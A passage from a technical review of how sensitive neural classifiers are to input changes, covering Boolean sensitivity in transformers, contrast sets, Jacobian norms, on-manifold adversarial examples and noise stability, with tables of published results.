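| BiLSTM without pretraining | −0.82 |
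| RoBERTa | −0.05 |

The two simple models beat guessing by less on more sensitive tasks, while RoBERTa's gains over guessing were unrelated to sensitivity. These figures are based on replacements from XLNet, and replacements from u-PMLM gave similar figures. The exact values are uncertain because there are so few tasks, but the difference between RoBERTa and the other two models is large.

A bag of embeddings averages the embeddings of the words in a text. In a text of *n* words, each word supplies only 1/*n* of the average, so replacing one word can't change the average much. Hahn and colleagues prove that such a model's block sensitivity has an upper bound that doesn't increase with the length of the text. An LSTM has no such bound and can represent PARITY exactly, but it has trouble learning sensitive functions. When Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on every possible input of up to 15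 bits, the networks fitted low-sensitivity functions perfectly but did little better than chance on high-sensitivity ones after 100,000 training steps.

The BiLSTM from the previous section is the clearest real example of low sensitivity without robustness. Its sensitivity on RTE stayed at about 0.5, but its accuracy was no better than chance. RoBERTa was far more sensitive on RTE and also far more accurate.

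Sensitivity also varies within a task. The most sensitive film reviews mixed praise with complaint, such as "painfully funny ode to bad behavior", in which annotators labelled three phrases positive and five negative. All three models made more mistakes on sensitive reviews, though RoBERTa did best on them. A classifier that does well in tests on purely positive or negative reviews may do much worse on mixed ones, where a small edit is more likely to change the answer.

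### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Most researchers who study adversarial examples assume that a small enough perturbation doesn't change the true label, so any change in the classifier's output is an error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when this assumption fails, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In one of their examples, changing just 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

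Moving the same 3 slightly to one side can alter many more than 20 pixels, and it is still a 3. Suppose developers train a classifier to give the same answer for every image that differs from the original by no more than a fixed number of pixels. A limit of 20 or more covers the 5, so the classifier learns to call it a 3. A lower limit avoids this error but doesn't cover the shifted 3, so the classifier may wrongly change its answer for that image.

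To solve the problem, a better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of another digit. Such a measure would let anyone classify images perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing it is therefore as hard as classifying the images.

To test how far existing classifiers were affected, the researchers altered digits so that people would read them differently from the originals. For each original, their program found the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the original look more like it. One of the researchers also altered some digits by hand. Each pixel's value could change by up to 0.4 of its range. Forty people labelled altered and unaltered digits, and most of them read a different digit from the original in 37% of the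 program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

On the program's successful images, an ordinary network agreed with the human labels 51% of the time. Five networks designed to resist adversarial examples agreed only 8% to 27% of the time. Some of those five were designed for other kinds or sizes of perturbation, so this is not a fair ranking of the defences. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks that differed only in the size of perturbation they had to withstand, and the networks trained for larger perturbations agreed with the human labels less often.

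A mathematical proof showed that, for 87% of test images, one network would still return the correct original label after any change to the pixels within the 0.4 limit. On the program's 100 altered images, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the output stays the same, which is accurate only when the true label stays the same too.

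According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network can ignore such changes and still score well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this collection is an 8, and it remains useful under perturbations of this size, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Slightly shifting and rotating the training images made such clues less useful and improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary one.

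At the time, MNIST was the only image task for which anyone could train networks this resistant to perturbation, so the size of the effect on photographs could only be guessed. But there is evidence of a similar trade-off in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) attacked classifiers by swapping words for synonyms, which should leave the true label unchanged, and by swapping one word for its antonym, which should usually change it. The task, MNLI, is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT after four kinds of training. SAFER and A2T are methods for resisting synonym attacks.

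| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER greatly reduced the errors from synonyms but somewhat increased those from antonyms. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed either effect. Balanced training reduced both kinds of error. It teaches the network to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version.

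The trade-off therefore looks avoidable. A2T also cut synonym errors substantially without adding antonym errors, which suggests that antonym errors start to rise when developers push very hard for stability. The absolute error rates are less reliable than the comparisons, because the word swaps don't always work as intended. One "synonym" version reads "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles", which is well outside the data distribution, and some antonym swaps leave the true label unchanged.

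### Contrast sets

A test made only of label-preserving changes can't detect excessive invariance, and a constant classifier would pass it. Contrast sets can detect it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define a contrast set as a group of inputs close to a given test input, typically chosen to have different true labels from it. For example, if a caption correctly describes two "chow dogs" face to face in a photograph, replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes the caption false.

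Adversarial examples are nearly the reverse, since they keep the true label and target a classifier's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues recommend that people who know the task write the edits by hand, without checking them against any model, so that the set doesn't just reflect one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes.

Their main measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. They made contrast sets for ten existing tasks and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results were:

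| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edited items weren't simply harder. When the researchers tested themselves on their colleagues' edits, their score on film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. Their largest drop across the four tasks they tried was 6.8 points.

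The last row of the table shows excessive invariance in ordinary English, found without searching for strange inputs. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. Such cases have only two plausible answers, so a consistency of 17.3% means that the model hardly ever changed its answer when the phrase changed. It seems to have learned which of the two words usually takes "with" and to have ignored the rest.

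A low score on a contrast set proves that a model's decision boundary (the line between inputs that get different labels) is wrong near some inputs, but a high score doesn't prove that the boundary is right, since no one can write every possible edit. Consistency also doesn't estimate how often errors occur in use, because experts choose the edits instead of drawing them from the data distribution. A set containing only label-changing edits favours classifiers that change their answers too readily, so an evaluation needs label-preserving pairs as well. For example, the brittle classifier in the invented example would get 18 of the 20 label-changing pairs right.

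The scores in the table are from 2020, but the method is still in use. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) applies it to detecting misogyny in a mixture of Hindi and English, where a text may use a slur, quote it or condemn it. Simple classifiers had accuracies between 0.68 and 0.93 but a pair consistency of at most 0.82, because a pair with one correct answer counts as half right for accuracy and wrong for consistency. A frontier language model scored 1.000 on both measures, but it had also written the items, so its result is a best case and not a fair test.

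Language models can now do some of the editing too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model minimally rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, and the evaluator checks whether the answer changes to that option.

Even without a true label, we can sometimes tell from logic whether two answers should match. *CAPE* (2025) gave language models personality questionnaires containing 38 pairs of similar statements and 73 pairs of opposing ones, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models answered the similar pairs consistently but often failed to reverse their answers on the opposing pairs. Testing only the similar pairs would have made these models look reliable.

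Some developers now train with both errors in mind. A user's demographic group usually shouldn't affect the quality of a chatbot's answer, but sometimes it is relevant to the question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that standard training methods such as reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. They trained models on matched prompts that differed only in demographic details, and separately tested cases in which those details mattered. The differences in quality shrank, and the models still adapted their answers when they should.

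### Why transformers lean towards low sensitivity

RoBERTa and most current language models are transformers, networks that use weighted averages to pass information between positions in the text. Transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, even when the target function is more sensitive.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs. When they set the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at random, the transformers computed less sensitive functions. They then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until neither made errors on those strings. The transformers again computed less sensitive functions.

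This bias is useful when the target function also has low sensitivity. When trained on functions that depend on only a few bits, with 10% noise in the training labels, the transformers learned the correct rule almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

Hahn and Rofin explain the bias through the loss landscape. The loss is a measure of a network's error, and one can picture it as the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the parameters. Training moves downhill. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

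1. A transformer that averages over *n* bits barely notices when one of them flips, because the average moves by only about 1/*n*.
2. To compute PARITY, the network has to turn this tiny difference into a complete reversal of its output.
3. It can do so with layer normalisation, a step that divides a set of values by their spread. If the spread is close to zero, the division magnifies small differences enormously.
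4. Keeping the spread that close to zero requires a delicate balance among the parameters. A slight nudge to them upsets it, and most of the sensitivity disappears.

A transformer that computes a very sensitive function therefore sits at the bottom of a narrow hole in the landscape, with much higher loss all around. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output when one nudges all the parameters slightly in a random direction. For outputs of −1 and +1, they prove that on very long inputs

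sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/*n* − a term that becomes tiny in wide networks

For PARITY, the average sensitivity is *n*, so the sharpness is at least about 1, no matter how small the nudge is. That is the error a network would make by returning 0, halfway between the two answers, on every input. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the average sensitivity divided by *n* falls towards zero as the input gets longer, so the theorem doesn't imply that the minimum must be sharp.

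Their experiments fit this account. On inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of transformers trained on PARITY rose with input length, while for FIRST and MAJORITY it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible inputs to random 10-bit functions. The transformers' outputs on the remaining inputs made the whole function less sensitive than the target, and this effect was stronger with less training data.

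The theorem describes the loss landscape, and the claim that training avoids narrow minima rests on other evidence. The theorem also applies to a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps. If the transformer can write down the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Sharpness then stayed low even at lengths of around 300 bits. Language models that write out their reasoning may therefore avoid much of this limitation.

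Average sensitivity doesn't capture the whole bias. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) looks at the sensitivity of each input. It proves that a transformer with randomly chosen parameters will, with probability 1, have some inputs at every large enough length for which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. PARITY and FIRST have no such inputs, so the settings that compute either function at all lengths have zero volume in parameter space, even though the average sensitivity of FIRST is only 1.

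In practice, transformers learn FIRST easily at moderate lengths, so the theorem must apply only to longer inputs. By a rough calculation, it implies that a network of width 4,096 with 32 layers has about *n*⁵⁹ zero-sensitivity inputs. There are only 2ⁿ inputs altogether, so this can't hold until *n* is over 500. MAJORITY has a vast number of zero-sensitivity inputs, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY takes up a positive volume, and their transformers learned it reliably.

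*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is not the right measure for studying this bias, partly because the theory is hard to extend from bits to the real-valued functions that networks compute.

Noise in the training data can push a transformer further towards low sensitivity. Peters and colleagues flipped bits of the training inputs at random but kept the labels of the clean originals. Suppose the target is the three-bit AND function and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If the noisy input is 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the better guess is 0. Every other noisy input is even less likely to have come from 111, so the best rule for the noisy data is to return 0 always. This rule is wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for AND itself. A learner that minimises its error on these data will therefore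 have a sensitivity of 0, although the target has a sensitivity of 0.75.

Peters and colleagues prove that for random functions on many bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the target. In 3,200 experiments with functions of a few bits, the best rule was never more sensitive than the target. The transformers came close to the best possible score on noisy validation data but generally failed to recover the target. PARITY and MAJORITY on an odd number of bits are exceptions, since each is its own best rule under noise. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy inputs.

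These failures alone don't show that the bias towards low sensitivity is responsible, because any learner that minimises error would prefer the rule with the lower error. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a target function with nearly the same error on noisy data as a much less sensitive rule. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. When the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity to the loss, some transformers learned the target instead, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths.

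The effect depends on fairly high noise rates and, in these experiments, on independent flips, so it is unclear how much ordinary text errors would cause it. Where it does occur, an evaluator needs clean inputs with known true labels to detect it, because the simpler rule scores at least as well on equally noisy data.

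## How is sensitivity measured for images, on and off the data distribution?

A pixel's value can change by any amount, unlike a bit, which can only be flipped, or a word, which can only be replaced, so anyone measuring an image classifier's sensitivity has to choose the size of the change. One can make the change small enough to estimate its effect with derivatives, or add random noise of a chosen strength and count how often the label changes.

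### The Jacobian norm

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used tiny steps. An image classifier usually returns a probability for each label. Its Jacobian is a table with one row per label and one column per pixel:

*J*ᵢⱼ = how fast the probability of label *i* changes as pixel *j* changes

The Jacobian norm at an image, written ‖*J*‖, is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. Novak and colleagues average this norm over test images. Like the Boolean count, the average doesn't require true labels.

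The norm gives the expected effect of very faint noise, which adds to each pixel *j* an independent random number δⱼ with mean 0 and a tiny variance ε.

1. Over such a small step the classifier is almost linear, so the probability of label *i* changes by about *J*ᵢ₁δ₁ + *J*ᵢ₂δ₂ + …, with one term per pixel.
2. Squaring this sum gives terms of the form *J*ᵢⱼ*J*ᵢₖδⱼδₖ.
3. The noise on one pixel is independent of the noise on another, so δⱼδₖ averages to 0 when *j* and *k* are different pixels. When they are the same pixel, it averages to ε.
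4. Only the terms *J*ᵢⱼ²ε remain. Adding them up over all labels and pixels gives

expected squared change in the output ≈ ε‖*J*‖²

Suppose a classifier has three input pixels and two labels, and the probability of the first label changes at rates of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 as the respective pixels change. The second label's rates are the opposite, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The squares of all six rates sum to 2 × (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.28, so the norm is about 0.53. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each pixel changes the output by about 0.005.

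This measure is closely related to the Boolean one. With bits coded as −1 and +1, a flip changes a bit by 2, so squaring the change in output and dividing by four, as Hahn and Rofin do, gives the squared change per unit of input. The squared Jacobian norm sums the same quantity for infinitesimal steps, and the sum for each column corresponds to the influence of a single bit.

Building the whole Jacobian of a large network takes too much time and memory, as *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) points out. The usual alternative is to multiply the Jacobian by random vectors, which standard software can do without building it. By the derivation above, the squared lengths of the results average to ‖*J*‖² if the vectors have independent entries with variance 1.

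### Near the training data and away from it

A function's sensitivity depends heavily on where one measures it. Novak and colleagues give the example of *x*³ sin(*x*), which looks more complicated than *x* but is nearly constant between −0.01 and 0.01, where *x* still rises steadily.

To see whether neural networks behave like this, they trained one on the MNIST digits until it labelled every training image correctly. They then moved through the space of possible images along three kinds of closed path:

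- a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a real digit
- an ellipse through three training images of different digits, with blends of those digits in between
- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit, where the blends look more like real digits

They computed the Jacobian norm along each path and counted how often the path crossed from one linear region into another. Networks of this type divide the space of images into a great many small regions and compute a different linear function in each.

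Both measures stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. On the other two kinds of path, both dropped sharply near each training image. Between the training images, the network was less stable when the images showed different digits than when they showed the same digit.

Some of this has little to do with how realistic the images are. The output must change somewhere along a path from a 3 to a 7 because the label changes. Confidence also affects the Jacobian norm. With two labels, a probability *p* changes at *p*(1 − *p*) times the rate of the network's underlying score. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999, so a network trained to be confident about certain images will have a small Jacobian norm there. But the count of region crossings does not depend on the final probabilities, and it also fell near the training images. The contrast with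 random ellipses therefore seems real, although the experiment used images that the network had already fitted.

### The link with generalisation

Novak and colleagues also compared thousands of networks on four collections of images to study the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Nearly all the networks had perfect or almost perfect training accuracy. This restriction excludes classifiers that are insensitive only because they ignore their input.

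Some comparisons used pairs of networks that differed in a single respect. Four changes each reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm: training on correct labels instead of random ones, adding shifted copies of the training images, using ReLUs (units that output 0 for any negative input), and updating the network on small batches of images instead of the whole training set at once. When the researchers varied everything together, a lower norm still went with a smaller gap on all four image collections. The number of region crossings tracked the gap less closely, because larger networks have more crossings whether or not they generalise better.

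The norm was a poorer guide to single images. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones. This can happen because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes the norm small when the network is confident, even if it is wrong. A low norm at one image therefore doesn't show that the label is right.

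All the networks were fully connected, an older design in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Novak and colleagues also warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there is less reason to expect the right answer to be stable. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a related finding from later theory and experiments, which link a stable Jacobian at the start of training, before the network has learned anything, to better generalisation.

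### Adding noise to one patch at a time

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, used larger changes and counted labels, which is closer to the Boolean definition. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues treat each patch as the counterpart of a bit:

sensitivity = the average share of patches for which adding noise to that patch alone changes the predicted label

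The noise adds an independent random amount, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), to each value in the patch. Because the measure is a share of the patches, not a total, it corresponds to average sensitivity divided by *n*.

The experiments compared vision transformers with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and with other designs. On each image dataset, the networks had similar accuracy.

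| Images | Network | Type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 0.3673 |
| | ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.0827 |
| | ConvMixer | Convolutional, with patches | 0.0829 |
| | ViT-small | Transformer | 0.0050 |
| | ViT-simple | Transformer | 0.0014 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.0516 |
| | ViT-small | Transformer | 0.0147 |
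| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Network with LeakyReLU units | Fully connected | 0.0559 |
| | Three-layer network | Convolutional | 0.0453 |
| | ViT-small | Transformer | 0.0098 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | ConvNext | Convolutional | 0.0342 |
| | ViT/L-16 | Transformer | 0.0191 |

On CIFAR-10, noise in a single patch changed ResNet-18's label about one time in 12 and ViT-small's about one time in 200. ConvMixer also processes images in patches, as ViT-small does, but its sensitivity was almost the same as ResNet-18's, so patches alone probably don't explain the transformer's lower sensitivity.

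The difference varies a lot. On ImageNet, where the networks were large and pretrained, the convolutional network was less than twice as sensitive as the transformer. On CIFAR-10, the two purely convolutional networks differed by a factor of more than four. Vasudeva and colleagues took these measurements on training images because they wanted to know which functions each design tends to learn. An evaluation would use new images.

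The result also depends on how much of the image the noise covers. With weaker noise over the whole CIFAR-10 image, the sensitivities were 0.0172 for ResNet-18 and 0.0082 for ViT-small. ResNet-18 was about twice as sensitive as ViT-small, compared with over 16 times for noise in single patches. Vasudeva and colleagues prefer patch noise because it separates the architectures more clearly. That makes it a reasonable tool for studying architectures, but doesn't show that it better predicts reliability in use.

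### Corrupted photographs and a sensitivity penalty

Vasudeva and colleagues tested reliability more directly with CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images altered by 14 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage. People still recognize the same objects in the corrupted images. The two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost every kind of corruption.

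The designs differ in many ways besides sensitivity, so this comparison can't show that low sensitivity is the cause. The researchers therefore trained two more versions of ViT-small to be less sensitive. For one, they penalized any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on the same image with noise in a random patch. For the other, they added noisy copies of the training images with the original labels. Both versions were less sensitive than the ordinary ViT-small and more accurate on corrupted images, especially those with noise or blur.

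This is better evidence because the architecture stayed the same. But we should expect a network trained with noise to handle noise better, and blur also removes fine detail. The improvement on the other corruptions is more informative, but it was smaller. CIFAR-10-C also includes only changes that preserve the true label, so testing on it can't show whether the penalty made the network ignore changes that do alter it.

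The penalty also made the network more stable under changes to its parameters. Small random changes to the parameters altered 53% of the ordinary network's predictions and 40% of the penalised network's. This fits the link between sensitivity and sharp minima that Hahn and Rofin proved for functions of bits.

### Does noise respect the data distribution?

Vasudeva and colleagues chose noise over random replacement patches so that the altered patch would stay close to the original. Their ImageNet noise had a variance of 15, or a standard deviation of nearly 4, which would obliterate the patch if the pixels were rescaled in the usual way, so that values vary by about 1 across the dataset. Even when the altered patch stays close to the original, the image may be implausible, because cameras don't take clear photographs with one square of static in them.

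Even faint noise is a problem because of where natural images lie in the space of all images. Neighbouring pixels are mostly similar, edges continue, and objects have familiar shapes, so realistic images are thought to occupy a thin region of that space, called the data manifold. A manifold generalises the idea of a curved surface. An image can change in far fewer independent directions while staying on the data manifold than the surrounding space allows, just as a point that stays on the Earth's surface can move north or east but not up.

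Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 independent directions. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, counting red, green and blue separately. Gaussian noise spreads its squared length evenly over all directions, so on average less than 1% of it (20/3,072) lies along a 20-dimensional manifold, and the rest points away from realistic images. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, make the same observation and conclude that noisy copies of data are usually unlikely or uninformative examples.

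An invented case with two pixels shows how much this can distort a measurement. Suppose the two pixels are always equal in real images, and a classifier's score is *x*₁ + 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂). On real images the second term is always 0, so the score equals their shared brightness. The score's rates of change with respect to the two pixels are 11 and −10, and their squares sum to 221. But along the only direction in which real images vary, the squared rate of change is 0.5. Almost all the measured sensitivity comes from changes that produce images that never occur, as with PARITY on three bits that always agree.

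Novak and colleagues thus measure the Jacobian norm at inputs from the data distribution, but the neighbours it takes into account can lie off that distribution. Keeping only the part of the noise that lies along the manifold would fix this. Jacobsen and colleagues do so for surfaces whose equations they know, such as a sphere or a rolled-up sheet, and prove that training with this noise penalises only changes in output along the surface. On the rolled-up sheet, noise along the surface cut a small network's error by about half, while ordinary noise made no difference. On the sphere, neither kind helped much. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of photographs, so researchers have to learn an approximation.

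### Moving within a model of realistic images

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) used a generative model for this. The model's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. A small change to the code produces a different but, ideally, still realistic image. For example, the tail of a handwritten 8 might disappear, or a pullover might lose its collar.

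They first asked whether ordinary adversarial examples are realistic in this sense. To answer exactly, they needed a known manifold, so they generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, tilted, scaled and rotated. They attacked a classifier by altering pixels within a fixed limit, then searched for the closest letter that their generating process could have produced. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold. The results were similar on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where the researchers had to estimate the manifold from neighbouring images.

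They then searched for errors on the manifold. Their program encoded an image, looked for a small change to the code that would make the classifier err, and decoded the result. To keep the true label the same, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so a changed code for a 5 should still produce a 5. On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones and usually involved larger changes to the pixels.

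Stutz and colleagues trained the same network on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images to compare both kinds of robustness with generalisation. More training data reduced both the error rate on new images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", since an on-manifold adversarial example is an error on an image that could occur naturally.

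The argument is convincing, but an image that could occur is not necessarily likely to occur. An on-manifold attack still searches for the worst image in a neighbourhood, and that image may be rare. The attack's success rate can therefore be much higher than the ordinary error rate, even if the two rates fall together. Measuring a true average would require drawing changes to the code at random, in proportion to how often the resulting images occur, and counting how many change the label. This would be the closest image counterpart to how Hahn and colleagues use a language model.

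The quality of the generative model limits the method. On-manifold robustness was closely related to generalisation for letters and handwritten characters, but less closely for Fashion-MNIST. For photographs of faces, the generative models of the time produced mostly unrealistic examples.

### How vulnerable are classifiers on the manifold?

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found that classifiers can be attacked on the data manifold, even if ordinary adversarial examples leave it. They attacked classifiers both in the ordinary way and by perturbing the latent codes of generative models. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network after four kinds of training.

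| Training | Unaltered images | Under ordinary attack | Under on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Against ordinary attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Against on-manifold attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Against both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

On both MNIST and ImageNet, training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection from the other. A good score against ordinary adversarial examples is therefore a poor predictor of errors on the manifold.

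Xiao and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that on-manifold attacks are stronger than ordinary ones. Against ordinarily trained networks, the ordinary attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 3.9%, compared with 10.7% for the on-manifold attack, and it did slightly more damage on ImageNet. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, since a small change to a latent code can alter the pixels by more than the ordinary attack allows.

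A second experiment gave both attacks the same limit on the size of the change. One attack could change images only in the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and the other only in the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second. The directions of most variation only roughly approximate the manifold, because moving along them doesn't guarantee a realistic image. But the experiment shows that an attack can succeed without using the directions in which real images vary least.

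The CIFAR-10 results also cast some doubt on the claim that on-manifold robustness is generalisation. Training against on-manifold attacks raised accuracy under those attacks from 3.4% to 26.7%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 13 percentage points. On ImageNet, the same kind of training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 74.7% to 78.1%. One likely explanation is that the CIFAR-10 generator modelled the data poorly, so the network learned the generator's mistakes.

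Generative models have improved a lot since then, but people can often still spot altered images. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate how modified images looked, using ImageNet photographs and adversarial versions of them from six attacks that don't limit how much individual pixels can change. Three of the attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. None of the six produced images that people rated about as unmodified as the real photographs.

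Automatic checks are a weak substitute for human ratings. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes an attack on detectors of AI-generated images. The attack adjusts the random starting point from which the generator Stable Diffusion produces an image. For the prompt "photo of a cat", the adversarial images had much the same CLIP scores as ordinary generated ones. These scores measure how well an image matches a description, so they show that the images still look like cats, but not that they look like natural photographs. The attack also stays on the manifold of Stable Diffusion's output, which differs from the manifold of real photographs.

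### The space around the manifold

Salvatore and colleagues studied how classifiers label the rest of image space. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network gave some label a probability above 90%. Repeating this many times gave them a sample of the images that the network confidently assigns to that label. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class by the same measure. Nearly all the samples looked like static.

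Each sample began as static and stopped changing as soon as the network was confident, so it kept most of the variety of its starting point. The figure of 3,060 therefore shows that every label's region reaches far into the static, but it does not fully describe the region's shape. The finding helps explain the random ellipses of Novak and colleagues. If every label's region is close to almost every image, a small step from an arbitrary point can easily lead from one label to another.

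Across 18 networks, those that better resisted ordinary adversarial examples had confident regions with fewer dimensions, and reaching those regions from static took larger changes. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. A few samples from these networks resembled a horse, a dog or a deer, and they came from the labels whose regions had the fewest dimensions. The 18 networks differ in many ways, so the correlation between robustness and the number of dimensions doesn't prove that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust.

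An average over the data distribution gives almost no weight to this static, and the Jacobian norm at natural images includes it only through the direction of the noise. Two networks could therefore have similar average sensitivities on realistic images but behave very differently everywhere else.

### Noise stability

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida raise a more mathematical objection to average sensitivity, which is that a real number has no opposite to flip to. One can divide its range into a fixed set of values, but they consider the resulting definitions cumbersome and impractical to estimate by sampling.

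They also argue that average sensitivity fails to explain how language models use their input. They measured each token's influence by the average size of the output's gradient with respect to that token. In texts of 256 tokens, they found only 5 to 10 tokens that each had at least a tenth of the total influence, while Friedgut's theorem allowed for up to 1,024. This comparison is less striking than it looks, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. But 5 to 10 such tokens together have at least half of the influence, so it is concentrated in a small part of the text.

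Their alternative, noise stability, disturbs every input at once. For bits, one takes a random string and makes a noisy copy, keeping each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redrawing it. With outputs of −1 and +1, the noise stability is the average product of the two outputs. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The continuous version replaces the bits with independent Gaussian numbers:

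Stab(*f*) = the average of *f*(*X*) × *f*(*Y*), where *Y* = ρ*X* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*

Here *X* and *Z* are independent lists of Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights ρ and √(1 − ρ²) give *Y* the same distribution as *X*. When ρ is close to 1, *Y* is a slightly noisy copy of *X*, and when ρ is 0, the two are unrelated.

Like average sensitivity, noise stability depends on how a function divides its weight among small and large parity checks. A parity check on *k* bits contributes its share of the weight multiplied by ρᵏ, so noise suppresses larger checks more. With ρ = 0.9, the stability is 0.9 for FIRST, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9³ = 0.86 for three-bit MAJORITY and 0.9³ = 0.73 for three-bit PARITY. In the continuous version, polynomials replace the parity checks, and their degree replaces the number of bits.

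High stability therefore limits how much of a function can be complex. Suppose the shares add up to 1 and parts of degree *T* or higher have a combined share *w*. Noise multiplies those parts by at most ρᵀ, so the stability is at most 1 − *w*(1 − ρᵀ). If the measured stability is 1 − δ, it follows that

*w* ≤ δ/(1 − ρᵀ)

For example, a stability of 0.98 at ρ = 0.9 means that parts of degree 15 or higher have at most 2.5% of the total. The average sensitivity, divided by 15, is also an upper limit on this share. Haris and colleagues computed both bounds for four language models with inputs of 256 tokens:

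| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
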